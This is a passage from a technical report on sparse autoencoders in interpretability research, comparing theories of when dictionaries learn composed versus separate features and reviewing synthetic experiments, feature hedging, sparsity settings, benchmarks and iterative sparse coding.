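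If colored shapes have fixed strength and all pairings are equally common, the nine kinds of input lie on nine rays, so the narrowest globally optimal dictionary has nine latents, one for each pairing. The six-latent dictionary also satisfies the local condition once the decoder's offset has moved to the center of the data. (Both results are original calculations.) If color and shape vary in strength, every mixture lies on its own ray, and only the amount of data limits the splitting.

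Practical dictionaries are far from this limit. Bricken and colleagues would have needed a dictionary about 60,000 times as wide as their largest to give every training vector its own latent. Dorrell calls the very wide setting unrealistic and uses it to show which way extra width pushes an L1-trained dictionary.

### Atomic features

Peng and colleagues assume in Postulate 1 that each of the network's activation vectors is exactly a weighted sum of feature directions $a_i$ from a dictionary of $M$ directions, with strengths $z_i$ as the weights. No strength is negative, at most $K$ are nonzero for any input, and the directions have the lower restricted isometry property for sparsity $K$. They call these underlying features atoms.

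Theorem 1 adds a condition called richness. For every set of $K$ atoms, consider the inputs that contain no other atoms. Their strengths must occur in so many different mixtures that no finite number of lower-dimensional slices contains them all. With $K = 2$, the mixtures must not all lie on finitely many lines through the origin. If this holds, any other dictionary that has the restricted isometry property and fits every input exactly faces three limits:

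- It can't describe every input with fewer than $K$ active latents, however many latents it has.
- If it has $M$ latents and needs at most $K$ at a time, it is the atomic dictionary in a different order.
- If it has fewer than $M$ latents, some input requires at least $2K$ active ones.

In terms of the "sidewalktree" vocabulary, removing even one word from the ideal dictionary doubles the longest description.

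Features become identifiable because they occur in different combinations. The proof starts from the fact that a finite dictionary has only finitely many sets of $k$ latents. If the strengths of "blue" and "square" fill a plane, finitely many lines can't cover it, so some set of latents must span the whole plane, which takes at least two latents. The plane of "blue" and "square" meets the plane of "blue" and "large" only along the "blue" direction. A competing dictionary that spans each plane with two latents must therefore use a shared latent that points along "blue".

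### Colored shapes and the richness condition

The following check of the colored-shapes example is original to this report. The example has six atoms, and each input contains two, so $M = 6$ and $K = 2$. The nine-latent dictionary fits every input exactly with one active latent, and it has the restricted isometry property for $k = 1$. Theorem 1 rules out such a dictionary for rich data, so the data here can't be rich.

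The colored shapes fail the richness condition in two ways. First, the condition requires all 15 pairs of atoms to occur, including "blue" with "red" and "circle" with "square", but six pairs never do because colors exclude one another and so do shapes. Second, the two atoms in each of the other nine pairs have a fixed ratio of strengths, so all blue squares, for example, lie on one line instead of filling a plane.

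The fixed ratios cause the ambiguity. Suppose colors still exclude one another, but the strengths of color and shape vary independently. Richness still fails, because no input is both blue and red. But the plane of "blue" and "square" now meets the plane of "blue" and "circle" along the "blue" direction, so the argument from the proof applies to all six atoms and the conclusion of Theorem 1 still holds. Suppose instead that any two of the six atoms can occur together, but always with equal strength. A dictionary of 15 pair latents then fits every input with one active latent, so the atoms are not identifiable.

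The standard illustration is therefore a special case that depends on features whose strengths rise and fall together. How common such features are in language models has to be measured. A concept that is either present or absent, such as the language of a text, might have a nearly constant strength when present, while other concepts could vary widely in strength.

### Recovery by a dictionary that is too small

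Theorem 1 concerns perfect fits to every possible input. Trained SAEs usually have fewer latents than the network has features, and they fit a particular body of text only approximately. Theorem 2, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, addresses this case. It assumes a dictionary of $m < M$ latents with at most $K$ active at a time, no L1 penalty, and a squared error within a constant factor of the best possible.

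The data must meet two conditions. Whenever one atom is present, each other atom must be absent with at least some minimum probability $\rho$. For any set of atoms that occurs, the strengths must cover the full range of mixtures, with a probability density that is neither too high nor too low anywhere. These conditions allow mutually exclusive colors but rule out fixed ratios of strength, which matches the check above. To simplify the proof, Peng and colleagues also assume that every input contains exactly $K$ atoms.

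Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs that contain atom $i$, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all atoms outside the $m$ most common ones. The dictionary recovers atom $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. Recovery means that some decoder direction points almost exactly along $a_i$ and that the corresponding latent is active on almost the same inputs as the atom. A wider dictionary leaves a smaller tail, so more atoms pass the threshold. The most common atoms should therefore appear in small dictionaries and stay in all larger ones.

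The proof generalizes the argument about planes. It first shows that if the SAE reconstructs combinations of a set of atoms well, then some $K$ latents span nearly the same space as that set. It then intersects the spaces for different sets. The difficult case is a dictionary that uses many different sets of latents to cover different parts of one such space. Restricted isometry excludes this case because it prevents the code from changing abruptly between nearby vectors.

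The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, the number of guaranteed atoms grows only with the square root of the dictionary's width. The constant $C$ is a greater problem. For $K = 32$, the smallest sparsity setting in the paper's main experiments, the proof gives a $C$ with more than 3,000 digits (this report's calculation from the steps of the proof). No realistic distribution of features would meet such a threshold, so the theorem supports only a qualitative expectation about large dictionaries. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers only a vanishing fraction of the dictionary, and they report simulations in which SAEs recovered far more. They also found some tolerance for sparsity settings other than $K$.

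### Parents and children

Theorem 2 does not cover hierarchies, because a child feature never occurs without its parent. Theorem 3 extends it to families of one parent and two children. Theorem 3 assumes that the parent is present whenever a child is, that exactly one child is present at a time, and that each child occurs in at least a minimum share of cases. Feature strengths must again cover all mixtures. Under these conditions, a dictionary of width $m$ recovers all three members of a family if the family is common enough compared with the tail beyond the $m/3$ most common families.

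Recovery here refers only to when the latents are active. The directions remain partly open, because for a parent $i$ and a child $j$

$$z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + \mu z_j)\,a_i + z_j\,(a_j - \mu a_i)$$

for any number $\mu$. With a positive $\mu$, both latents are active on the same inputs as before, but the child's direction now has some of the parent's direction subtracted from it.

Negative values of $\mu$ lead to absorption. If "female name" and "Lily" always had equal strength, $\mu = -1$ would set the general latent to zero on "Lily" and add its direction to the specific one. Theorem 3 rules this out through its assumption about strengths. If the child is sometimes stronger than the parent, a negative $\mu$ would make the parent's activation negative on some inputs, which the theory does not allow. Recovery depends on strengths that vary freely, as with colored shapes. Real hierarchies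 may not satisfy this assumption, and the postulate does not imply that they do.

### Molecules

Peng and colleagues propose an informal model to explain why SAEs so often contain combined directions anyway. In this model, a "molecule" is a latent whose decoder direction mixes several atoms. If two atoms are strongly correlated, using one molecule for both saves a latent and shortens descriptions.

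Their main example is a family with a "pet" atom and two children, "dog" and "cat". The result depends on how many latents the SAE can spare for the family:

- With one latent, the direction is mostly "pet" with a little of each child, and the latent is active for all pets.
- With two latents, one stands for "pet" plus "dog" and the other for "pet" plus "cat". No latent is active for all pets.
- With three latents, the parent and both children can each have one.

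The general latent should therefore disappear in medium-sized dictionaries and return in larger ones. Peng and colleagues call this mesoscale feature splitting and report examples from two embedding models.

Width alone isn't enough, though, because the two-latent solution also needs only one active latent per pet instead of two. When $k$ is too low, training can therefore favor composed latents at any width. The same reasoning applies to "blue" and "square". On this account, a composed latent indicates that the SAE had too few latents or too low a $k$, and increasing both should split it into separate features.

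Molecules don't always behave like composed latents. Peng and colleagues found one that mixes directions for the word "transform", the Transformers franchise and electrical transformers. It is active when any of these topics is present, so it is polysemantic in the terms used here. A decoder direction that mixes several atoms doesn't show whether the latent requires all of them or responds to each. Peng and colleagues present the molecular model as a sketch for others to formalize. Until someone does, the model is flexible enough that one can explain any combined latent that persists in a large dictionary by saying that the dictionary is still too small or its sparsity is badly set.

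### Do the two theories conflict?

| | Dorrell | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | L1 penalty | At most $K$ active latents, with $K$ matched to the data |
| Width | Any, including unlimited | Theorem 2: fewer latents than underlying features |
| Data | Any finite data set | Strengths that cover all mixtures |
| Redundant directions | Allowed | Excluded by restricted isometry |
| Parent and child | Unstable together | Both recoverable |

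The theorems are compatible because they describe different optimization problems. The L1 penalty can always be reduced a little further by a new latent that points closer to the data, so it favors combined latents even after the reconstruction is perfect. With a fixed limit of $K$ active latents, a combined latent can't improve the objective once the separate features reconstruct every input within the limit. This also explains the opposite results for hierarchies. L1 penalizes both "dog" and "labrador" when they are active together, while a fixed limit adds no penalty as long as it leaves room for both.

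The two results also treat data and width differently. A finite data set can never satisfy the richness condition if $K$ is at least 2, because each data point lies on a single line and finitely many lines cover them all. Dorrell's limit gives each of these lines its own latent. Theorem 1, by contrast, assumes data so varied that no finite dictionary could do this. Real dictionaries are trained on many more data points than they have latents, which puts them closer to Theorem 1. But a few very common pairs of features could still each receive a fan of latents, because TopK training doesn't enforce restricted isometry and would avoid this only if the extra latents brought no benefit.

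The disagreement is over which idealization describes trained SAEs. An L1-trained SAE should follow Dorrell's analysis more closely, and enlarging it should produce ever narrower latents. A TopK SAE with a well-chosen $k$ should fit the theory of Peng and colleagues better. However, nobody knows $K$ for a language model, and the number of features per input surely varies. Any fixed $k$ is then too low for some inputs, and combined latents would still reduce the error on those inputs. Experiments are needed to show whether this pressure is strong enough to matter.

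### When the combination is the network's own feature

All of these results compare a dictionary with a presumed list of underlying features, and "blue square" might belong on that list. A network could add a separate direction $w$ whenever blue and square occur together, representing a blue square as $a_{\text{blue}} + a_{\text{square}} + w$. This would be useful if later layers need to respond to blue squares in a way that no weighted sum of color and shape allows. In that case, a latent for blue squares would be correct.

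Neither theory handles this case well. The direction $w$ is present only when "blue" is, so Dorrell's condition makes a separate latent for it unstable under L1. The penalty favors a merged latent along $a_{\text{blue}} + a_{\text{square}} + w$, which closely resembles an ordinary composition failure. Theorem 2 of Peng and colleagues excludes $w$ because it never occurs without "blue", and Theorem 3 excludes it because it has two parents and the theorem allows only one. Researchers who knew the directions for "blue" and "square" could check whether the latent has a component outside the plane those directions span. A latent within that plane adds nothing to the activation vector beyond color and shape, although later layers might still treat the combination as a unit.

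Networks may also have to represent which features belong together. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of a duck perched on a capybara. If the network only adds a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector, the result is the same as for a capybara perched on a duck. The same problem arises with colored shapes when an image contains two objects. A blue square beside a red circle and a red square beside a blue circle both give $a_{\text{blue}} + a_{\text{red}} + a_{\text{square}} + a_{\text{circle}}$. A network that has to distinguish these images needs more than a sum of color and shape vectors, and a dictionary that explains how the network distinguishes them would too.

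One mechanism in their survey is additive matrix binding. The network multiplies the vectors for the two objects by different matrices before adding them:

$$r = Ax + By.$$

The matrices act like labeled slots. If $A$ and $B$ are random rotations, "duck" in the first slot and "duck" in the second slot have nearly perpendicular directions, and a later layer can read each slot separately.

An SAE trained on such vectors would find two latents for every concept, one per slot. Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features. Each echo combines a concept with a role, such as "duck" and "on top", and there may be no general "duck" direction for the SAE to find. The vector $r$ is still a sparse sum of fixed directions, so it can satisfy Postulate 1 with the echoes as atoms. "Atomic" therefore means that a direction has no simpler parts in the activation space, though the concept it represents can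 be complex. Two atoms with different directions can also share a concept, and a researcher would need to know the matrices as well as the dictionary to match them.

Echoes could also cause attempts to steer a model to fail. In a hypothetical example from the survey, a layer adds a transformed copy of the previous token's vector to the current one. A probe for toxic text might then rely on the copy, while the next word depends mainly on the original direction. Subtracting the direction that best predicts toxicity would then do little to make the output less toxic. Wattenberg and Viégas call this scenario speculative and leave open whether real networks produce echo features on a large scale.

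With other mechanisms, the dictionary would not show the relation at all. A network might mark related items with matching identifiers that have no meaning of their own, and the corresponding latents would then have no sensible label. It might also represent a relation as the difference between two tokens' vectors. An SAE that processes one token's vector at a time could then recover every feature of each token and still miss how the tokens are related.

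## Synthetic experiments in which the true features are known

Synthetic data allow a direct test of these theories, because researchers can compare every decoder direction with the features they built in.

### Two colors and two shapes

Anders, Neo and colleagues ran the first direct test of Till's argument in March 2024. Their data have two sets of two features, like two colors and two shapes. Every input contains exactly one color and one shape, and all four pairings are equally common. Each feature in an input has a strength, which is a random number between 0 and 1. In one version, the color and the shape have the same strength, and in the other, their strengths are independent.

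A small network compresses these inputs from four numbers to two and then tries to rebuild them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

The SAE's only input is $h$, a point in a plane. The network stored the two colors in opposite directions and the two shapes in opposite directions, at right angles to the colors. This surprised Anders, Neo and colleagues, because each feature is present in half of the inputs and networks usually use superposition only for rare features. The arrangement works because the two colors never occur together, so positions on one side of zero on the color line can represent one color and positions on the other side can represent the other.

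They then trained SAEs on 128 million of these points, using four latents and an L1 penalty. They tried five learning rates and five penalty strengths, with five runs per setting. An SAE's decoder directions lie along the color and shape lines if it learns the true features, and on the diagonals halfway between a color and a shape if it learns composed features.

When the strengths were equal, the SAEs mostly learned directions off the feature lines. In the setting the post shows in detail, all five runs learned pairings, and only one run found any true features. Changing the learning rate or the penalty did not solve the problem.

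When the strengths were independent, the pairings were cleaner, and the SAEs learned nearly perfect diagonals in almost every setting. A few runs with a high learning rate and a weak penalty found the separate features, but other runs with the same settings learned composed latents and reached a lower loss. Choosing the run with the lowest loss would therefore have given the wrong dictionary.

Anders, Neo and colleagues also made data in which 75% of the inputs contain only a color or only a shape. With this data, more SAEs found the true features, including some of the SAEs with the lowest loss, but others still learned combinations. The results showed no consistent trend with the learning rate or the penalty.

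### Whether the data single out the true features

One reader objected that the SAEs had not failed. Any two perpendicular lines in the plane can describe every point, given a latent for each of the four directions along them. The reader argued that the training data contain no information about which pair of lines the researchers intended, so a dictionary on the diagonals is as good as one on the feature lines.

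The objection is right about reconstruction, but when the strengths are independent, the data do distinguish the color and shape lines from the diagonals. The points fill a square evenly, and knowing a point's position along the color line reveals nothing about its position along the shape line. The diagonals lack this property, because a point far out along one diagonal must be close to zero on the other. Independent component analysis, which searches for statistically independent directions, could use this difference to recover the color and shape lines. (The calculations here are original and assume that all four directions have length one.)

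The L1 penalty favors the diagonals over the true features. The mean L1 falls steadily as the four-latent dictionary rotates from the feature lines to the diagonals, so the true features have the highest L1 of any orientation. The data contained enough information to identify the true features, but the training objective led the SAEs to miss them.

The experiment is consistent with the recovery theorems of Peng and colleagues, which assume restricted isometry. The stored features violate that condition because equal amounts of two opposite colors add up to zero. Any four directions in a plane would violate it, since any three of them are linearly dependent.

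Using two colors and two shapes also makes the setup unusually favorable to composition, because the four pairings need no more latents than the four separate features. Anders, Neo and colleagues point this out and expect SAEs to recover the separate features when the sets of colors and shapes are large. A commenter mentioned an earlier experiment with many more features and dimensions in which some settings had worked well. One of the authors replied that most of that experiment's scores were averages over all features, which could hide a failure on a few strongly correlated ones.

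### The objective's preference or poor training

The results on data in which 75% of inputs contain only one feature need a different explanation. By the earlier break-even calculation, L1 favors the diagonals only if more than about 78% of inputs contain both features, and here only 25% do. The mean L1 is about 0.63 on the feature lines and 0.77 on the diagonals, so the penalty favors the true features. This ranking holds at every penalty in the experiment, even after accounting for the shrinkage of activation values.

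The remaining composed latents therefore seem to occur because training did not reach the best solution. However, the small network may have arranged its features differently on these data, which would change the numbers somewhat.

The results with equal strengths also suggest poor training. In a comment on the post, Till noted that the best solution in that case has all four decoder directions exactly on the diagonals and that few of the SAEs came close to it. Moving from the feature lines to the diagonals reduces the L1 by about 29% with equal strengths and only 6% with independent strengths, yet the SAEs found the diagonals more reliably with independent strengths. Till suggested that SAEs with so few parameters might easily get stuck, and one of the authors replied that larger dictionaries seemed to get stuck less in preliminary tests.

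The experiment confirms that an L1 objective can favor combinations of features when the features always occur in pairs. It is much weaker evidence that this happens when features often occur alone.

### Why a penalty on similar directions did not help

Till's proposed penalty uses the cosine similarity between decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Anders, Neo and colleagues tested two versions, one penalizing the average cosine and the other the average absolute cosine. Neither helped the SAEs find the true features.

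The average cosine depends only on the angles between latents. Rotating the whole dictionary leaves these angles unchanged, so the penalty is the same on the diagonals as on the feature lines. Both arrangements reach the lowest possible value, because four unit vectors have the smallest average cosine whenever they sum to zero, as they do in both cases.

The penalty on absolute cosines led either to the same diagonals or to a dictionary in which two latents had collapsed onto the same direction. A collapsed latent has absolute cosines of 1, 0 and 0 with the other three, a total of 1. To reach the empty part of the plane, it would have to rotate through a position at 45 degrees to all three lines, where the total rises to about 2.1, and training cannot easily get past this increase. Completing the rotation would not lower the penalty either, since the penalty is the same for two opposite latents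 as for two identical ones.

This failure is partly specific to a plane with opposite features. In a larger space, a combined latent such as "blue square" would overlap with separate latents for "blue" and "square", and the penalty would discourage an SAE from learning all three. But the penalty would still not discourage an SAE from replacing perpendicular features with perpendicular mixtures of them.

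### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

The SAEs of Anders, Neo and colleagues had one latent for every feature. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied SAEs with fewer latents than features. Their simplest experiment used two perpendicular features of strength 1 and an SAE with a single latent. Feature 1 was present in 25% of inputs, and they varied how often feature 2 appeared with it.

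| Relation between the features | Feature 2 when feature 1 is present | Feature 2 when feature 1 is absent | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | Feature 1 only |
| Feature 2 requires feature 1 | 20% | 0% | Feature 1 plus about a quarter as much of feature 2 |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2, unless the L1 penalty is high |
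| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | Feature 1 minus some of feature 2 |

Chanin and colleagues call this mixing feature hedging. It lowers the reconstruction error because an imperfect description of both features can be better than a perfect description of one. Consider the case in which feature 2 requires feature 1. Let $P_1$ be the share of inputs with feature 1 alone and $P_{12}$ the share with both. If the learned offset is left out, the best direction for the single latent lies at an angle $\varphi$ from feature 1, where

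$$\tan 2\varphi = \frac{2P_{12}}{P_1}.$$

With shares of 20% and 5%, the angle is about 13 degrees, so the latent contains 0.24 units of feature 2 for each unit of feature 1. This original calculation agrees with the quarter in the experiment. The mixed direction's error is about 24% lower than that of feature 1 alone.

In the independent case, the SAE's offset included feature 2 at a strength of 0.2, its average over all inputs. The latent therefore only has to correct for how far feature 2 differs from that average when feature 1 is present. This difference is zero if the features are independent and positive or negative if they are correlated, which explains the signs in the table.

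A stronger L1 penalty prevents hedging only for positive correlations, because a latent that includes some of feature 2 is then also active when feature 2 occurs alone, which adds to the penalty. If feature 2 occurs only with feature 1, the latent is active on the same inputs whether or not it includes feature 2. An SAE with two latents learned both features correctly in the two correlated cases, as expected from the earlier arithmetic for features that rarely co-occur.

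A hedged latent responds mainly to one feature, although its decoder direction includes part of another, so it differs somewhat from a composed latent like "blue square". Extra latents give a dictionary room for combinations, but they reduce hedging because more features get a latent of their own. Hedging is therefore one kind of mixing that should become rarer as dictionaries grow, in line with the position of Peng and colleagues.

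Chanin and colleagues looked for the effect in Gemma-2-2b, Google's two-billion-parameter language model. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder directions had shifted along the new ones, compared with random directions. The shift was much larger in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above the random level at 65,536, the largest width they tested. In one example, they added a single latent, which came to respond to links to CSS style sheets in web pages. The latent that lost most of this direction had responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that appears in such links. The measurement shows that old latents contained part of what the new ones represent, but it can't show that the new latents are basic features.

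### Too few or too many active latents

A dictionary can also have enough latents but be allowed to use too few at a time. *Sparse but Wrong* first tests this with five perpendicular features, each present in 40% of inputs, so an input contains two on average. One feature has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. BatchTopK SAEs with an average L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly.

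With an average L0 of 1.8, the four latents for the other features all included some of the shared feature. The SAE started this test with the correct dictionary, so training had moved it away from that dictionary. Reversing the sign of the correlation reversed the sign of the mixing, and there was no mixing without correlation. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the true features.

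A larger test had 50 features, random correlations and a true average L0 of 11. An SAE with that L0 recovered every feature. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct but others were mixtures of features. At an L0 of 5, every latent was affected. At that L0, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features had an error of 4.88. Researchers who compare SAEs by their error at a given L0, a common practice, would therefore reject the correct dictionary.

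The paper explains this with a proof for TopK SAEs whose encoder and decoder share their weights. Suppose an input contains features $i$ and $j$ with strengths $m_i$ and $m_j$, but the TopK limit allows only latent $i$ to activate. Tilting latent $i$ toward feature $j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ lowers the squared error on this input by about $2\varepsilon m_i m_j$. On inputs where both latents are active or feature $j$ is absent, the error rises only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. For small enough $\varepsilon$, the decrease outweighs the increase, so the correct dictionary is not a local optimum.

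This argument predicts positive mixing even between uncorrelated features, but the experiments found no mixing between uncorrelated features and found negative mixing between negatively correlated ones. This is probably because the proof leaves out the offset, which can supply the average amount of a missing feature, as in the hedging experiment.

The proof applies whenever some inputs contain more features than the limit allows. In the five-feature model, about a third of inputs would contain three or more features if the features were independent. BatchTopK can use extra latents on these inputs by using fewer elsewhere in the batch, but plain TopK with $k = 2$ cannot. Setting $k$ to the average number of features may therefore not be enough for a TopK SAE. *Sparse but Wrong* does not test plain TopK separately and predicts that it will behave much like BatchTopK.

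Starting training with too low an L0 also causes errors that remain after the L0 is corrected. SAEs whose L0 began at 20 and gradually moved to the correct value of 11 learned the true features, but those that began at 2 and moved to 11 kept many incorrect latents.

The right L0 also depends on the width of the dictionary. When the SAE had only 25 latents for the 50 features, it did best near an L0 of 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present in an input. Even then, its latents contained parts of the features that had no latent of their own. A researcher who widens a dictionary would therefore also have to raise its L0, which complicates the idea that a single sparsity level suits the data.

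Without known features, researchers need an indirect way to choose L0. *Sparse but Wrong* uses the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions, since latents that mix in the same feature point in more similar directions. In the toy model, this average was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Predictions of labelled properties from a few of the SAEs' latents were also best near that value. Most publicly available SAEs with a listed L0 have a value below 100. Some of the curves are nearly flat over a wide range, so the method is better at ruling out very low values than at finding an exact optimum.

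### A benchmark with 16,384 features

Experiments with only a few features leave out much of what makes language models difficult. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a much larger synthetic data set, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. A few features are very common and most are rare. About two thirds of the features form hierarchies, in which a child can occur only with its parent and siblings never occur together. The features also have weak random correlations, and an average input contains 34 features.

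The SAEs in the benchmark have 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of true features, because dictionaries for language models are assumed to have fewer latents than the model has features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five runs each. They used F1 to score each latent as a detector for the feature that best matches its decoder direction. F1 combines the share of the latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent detects, and it equals 1 for a perfect detector.

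No SAE came close to that. The best design was the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested parts of the dictionary so that each part can reconstruct the input on its own. It reached about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information was available in the activation vectors. Reconstruction was again a poor guide to feature recovery. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to explain what is still missing, reconstructed the data best but recovered features poorly. When the researchers increased the interference between features by reducing the number of dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed the data even better while their latents got worse.

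The benchmark also lets researchers change one property at a time:

- **Correlation.** Stronger correlations generally improved reconstruction and slightly lowered F1, which is what one would expect if SAEs mix correlated features. The effect on decoder directions was unclear.
- **Hierarchy.** A deeper hierarchy left the ranking of the designs largely unchanged.
- **Variation in strength.** When strengths varied more, decoder directions moved closer to the true features, but F1 fell because weak activations are hard to distinguish from interference. Surprisingly, SAEs with an L1 penalty then had the most accurate directions of all.

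The result for varying strengths fits the identifiability theory, in which features can be recovered because their strengths occur in many different mixtures. It also shows that an L1 penalty does not always produce worse directions than fixing the number of active latents, even though L1 can favor combinations of features in small examples.

The benchmark is less informative about composition than its size suggests. In the standard version, the correlation between a typical pair of features is only about 0.05 before the hierarchy applies (this report's estimate from the published settings). Few unrelated features will therefore occur together often enough to favor a combined latent. The comparisons also keep the dictionary width at 4,096, so they do not show whether wider dictionaries learn more combinations.

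The scores do not identify composed latents either. In the colored-shapes example, a "blue square" latent would have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with "blue". Its F1 for "blue" would be 0.5, because it activates only on blue objects but misses two thirds of them. Absorption, hedging or interference could produce similar averages. A direct test would have to check whether a latent activates when two features occur together but not when either occurs alone.

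### From synthetic data to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present their benchmark as a lower bound. Its features are linear directions by construction, which is the case SAEs were designed for, so an SAE design that fails here is unlikely to work on a real model. They conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training, not the assumption that features are directions.

The argument requires the synthetic data to be no harder than real activations in other respects, and nobody can check this yet. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know how many features a language model has or how strongly those features correlate and overlap. They set the overlap close to what they would expect from a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b. If the model stores far fewer features, the benchmark could be harder than the real task. It could also be easier, because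 some concepts may not correspond to single directions.

Synthetic data are more reliable than language models for testing a proposed mechanism. The *Sparse but Wrong* experiments started from the correct dictionary and changed only L0, so they show that a low L0 can cause mixing. A similar pattern in a language model has more possible explanations. But a synthetic experiment cannot determine whether "the in mathematical text" is a combination or a feature of its own, because the researchers decide in advance what counts as a feature.

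Researchers can also use known features to test the measures they apply to language models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trains SAEs on the data from *SynthSAEBench* and checks whether widely used scores rise and fall with how well the SAEs recover the true features. One such score, sparse probing, measures how well a few latents predict a label. A score that fails this check is hard to trust on a language model, and even one that passes could mislead if the model's features are arranged differently from the synthetic ones.

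## Synthetic experiments with unseen combinations of concepts

If a dictionary has one latent for each color-shape pairing, a probe can find every blue object by adding up the latents for blue shapes. This fails for blue squares if they are missing from the training data, because the dictionary has no latent for them. A dictionary with separate latents for "blue" and "square" can describe a blue square without having been trained on one.

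Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested SAEs on such unseen combinations. They call the underlying features "concepts".

### Three concepts and a held-out pair

The smallest example has three concepts, stored as three directions in a plane. Training inputs contain either concepts 1 and 2 or concepts 2 and 3, and each concept has a random strength between 0 and 1. Test inputs contain concepts 1 and 3, which never occur together in training.

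A dictionary with one latent per concept can describe the new pair, concepts 1 and 3, by activating the latent for each. Suppose an SAE has instead learned one latent for "1 plus 2" and another for "2 plus 3". If both are active on the new pair, the reconstruction includes concept 2, which the input lacks. The SAE can't subtract concept 2 by making one of these latents negative, because activations are never negative.

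The training data make this mistake more likely. Every training input contains concept 2 along with either concept 1 or concept 3. Peng and colleagues' pet example has the same structure, with "pet" as concept 2 and "dog" and "cat" as the others. An SAE with only two latents would tend to merge concept 2 into each of the other concepts. The three directions are still visible in the data, because the concepts' strengths vary independently and the directions form the edges of the regions that the training points fill.

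Linear probes fail on the held-out pair for a geometric reason. Suppose a probe has to decide whether concept 1 has a strength above 0.5. In training, the answer must not depend on how much of concept 2 is present, so the probe's boundary runs parallel to direction 2. For the new pair, it would have to run parallel to direction 3. Barin Pacela and colleagues derive a formula for the resulting accuracy. If the three directions are 120 degrees apart, a probe that is perfect on the training pairs classifies 75% of the new inputs correctly. It misses half of those in which concept 1 is above the threshold. (This example applies their formula, which assumes that direction 1 is twice as long as the others.)

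The larger experiments have 50 to 10,000 concepts, usually with ten active at a time, and withhold from training only some of the combinations that include concept 1. In training, concept 1 occurs only with concepts from the first half of the list, while inputs without it can contain any of the others. Every test input combines concept 1 with concepts from the second half. The task is again to tell whether concept 1 is stronger than 0.5, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

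*Data Generation*, a page in the documentation of the paper's code, describes the split differently: training inputs without concept 1 also come only from the first half. The other half would then never occur in training, and the experiment would test unseen concepts instead of unseen combinations. The results fit the paper's description better. In one SAE trained on 100 concepts, 90% of the decoder directions were close to the true ones, which would hardly be possible if half of the concepts had been missing.

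### A trained encoder or a solver for each input

An SAE finds the activation values for an input in a single pass through its encoder. Classical sparse coding solves a separate optimization problem for each input. With the dictionary $W_d$ fixed, it looks for the activation values $f$ that minimize

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - W_d f \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1.$$

Barin Pacela and colleagues use a standard solver, the Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm (FISTA). It starts with all activation values at zero and repeats the update

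$$f^{(t+1)} = S_{\eta\lambda}\big(v^{(t)} - \eta\, W_d^\top (W_d v^{(t)} - x)\big).$$

The expression in parentheses adjusts the activation values, with step size $\eta$, to reduce the error between the current reconstruction and the input. The function $S_{\eta\lambda}$ then moves every value toward zero by $\eta\lambda$, setting to zero any value that would cross it. The vector $v^{(t)}$ is the latest estimate plus a fraction of its most recent change, a form of momentum that speeds up the search. About 100 repetitions were enough in these experiments.

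Repeated updates allow latents with similar directions to compete. Once one latent accounts for part of the input, that part disappears from the error and no longer activates the others. A one-pass encoder has to handle such overlaps with fixed weights fitted to the combinations in the training data. FISTA uses only the input and the dictionary, so it doesn't matter whether a combination is new.

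The encoder's shortfall compared with the best sparse code is called the amortization gap, because training an encoder spreads the work of finding sparse codes over many inputs. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an encoder with one linear step and a simple nonlinearity must have this gap when there are more concepts than dimensions. Before the nonlinearity, the encoder's outputs can vary in only as many independent ways as the activation vector has dimensions. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) also attributes the gap to an encoder that is too simple. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap can close only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough.

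Iterative solvers can also work with far fewer dimensions than linear methods. Barin Pacela and colleagues estimate that recovering 100 active concepts out of a million takes about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear solver and about 20,000 with a linear one. A typical language model has a few thousand dimensions. These estimates assume that the dictionary is known and has a property such as restricted isometry.

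If the dictionary is unknown, a method called DL-FISTA learns it by alternating between two steps. FISTA first finds activation values for the current dictionary, then a least-squares fit adjusts the dictionary to those values. An SAE learns its dictionary and encoder together, so an error in one can distort the other.

### How well the true dictionary works

The main score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It is based on the correlation between each latent's activation and each concept's strength across the test inputs. An algorithm pairs latents with concepts one to one to maximize the total correlation, and the MCC is the average correlation over these pairs. It equals 1 if the latents match the concepts apart from their order and scale.

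A low MCC doesn't show what went wrong. In the colored-shapes example, a "blue square" latent has a correlation of 0.5 with "blue", and the whole nine-latent dictionary has an MCC of 0.5 (calculated for this report). An SAE with correct directions could score just as low if its encoder activated the wrong latents.

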